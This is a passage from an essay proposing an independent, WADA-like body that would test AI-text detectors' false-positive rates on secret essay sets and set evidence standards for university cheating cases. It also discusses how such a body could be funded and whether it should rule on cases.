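An independent enforcement body's most valuable work would be testing detectors. If a detector flags none of *n* human-written texts, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 texts with no errors. Showing it separately for ten groups, such as native speakers of Arabic or students of chemistry, takes 30,000. No lecturer can collect that many, but a hundred universities could each contribute 300 supervised essays a year. The body would keep the texts secret so that companies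 couldn't train on them, and repeat the test whenever a company changed its product.

An independent enforcement body could also set a minimum standard of evidence, so that no university punished a student on a detector score alone. It could keep dated copies of exam records outside the university, as WADA did with its second copy of the Moscow data. Universities could also swap cases, with examiners from each interviewing a random sample of the other's students, so that neither judged its own fee-paying students.

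Someone other than detector companies or AI firms would have to fund the body. A small compulsory fee from every university would spread influence over it among many funders, but universities would then be funding their own inspector, much as governments and sports organizations fund WADA.

It is harder to decide whether an independent body should also rule on cases. The American boycott of WADA is over WADA's decision not to appeal in one case. A body that only tested detectors and published error rates would give its funders less reason to retaliate. But it could do nothing if a university buried its cheating cases. WADA has the power to appeal because a national agency might likewise protect its own athletes by clearing them.
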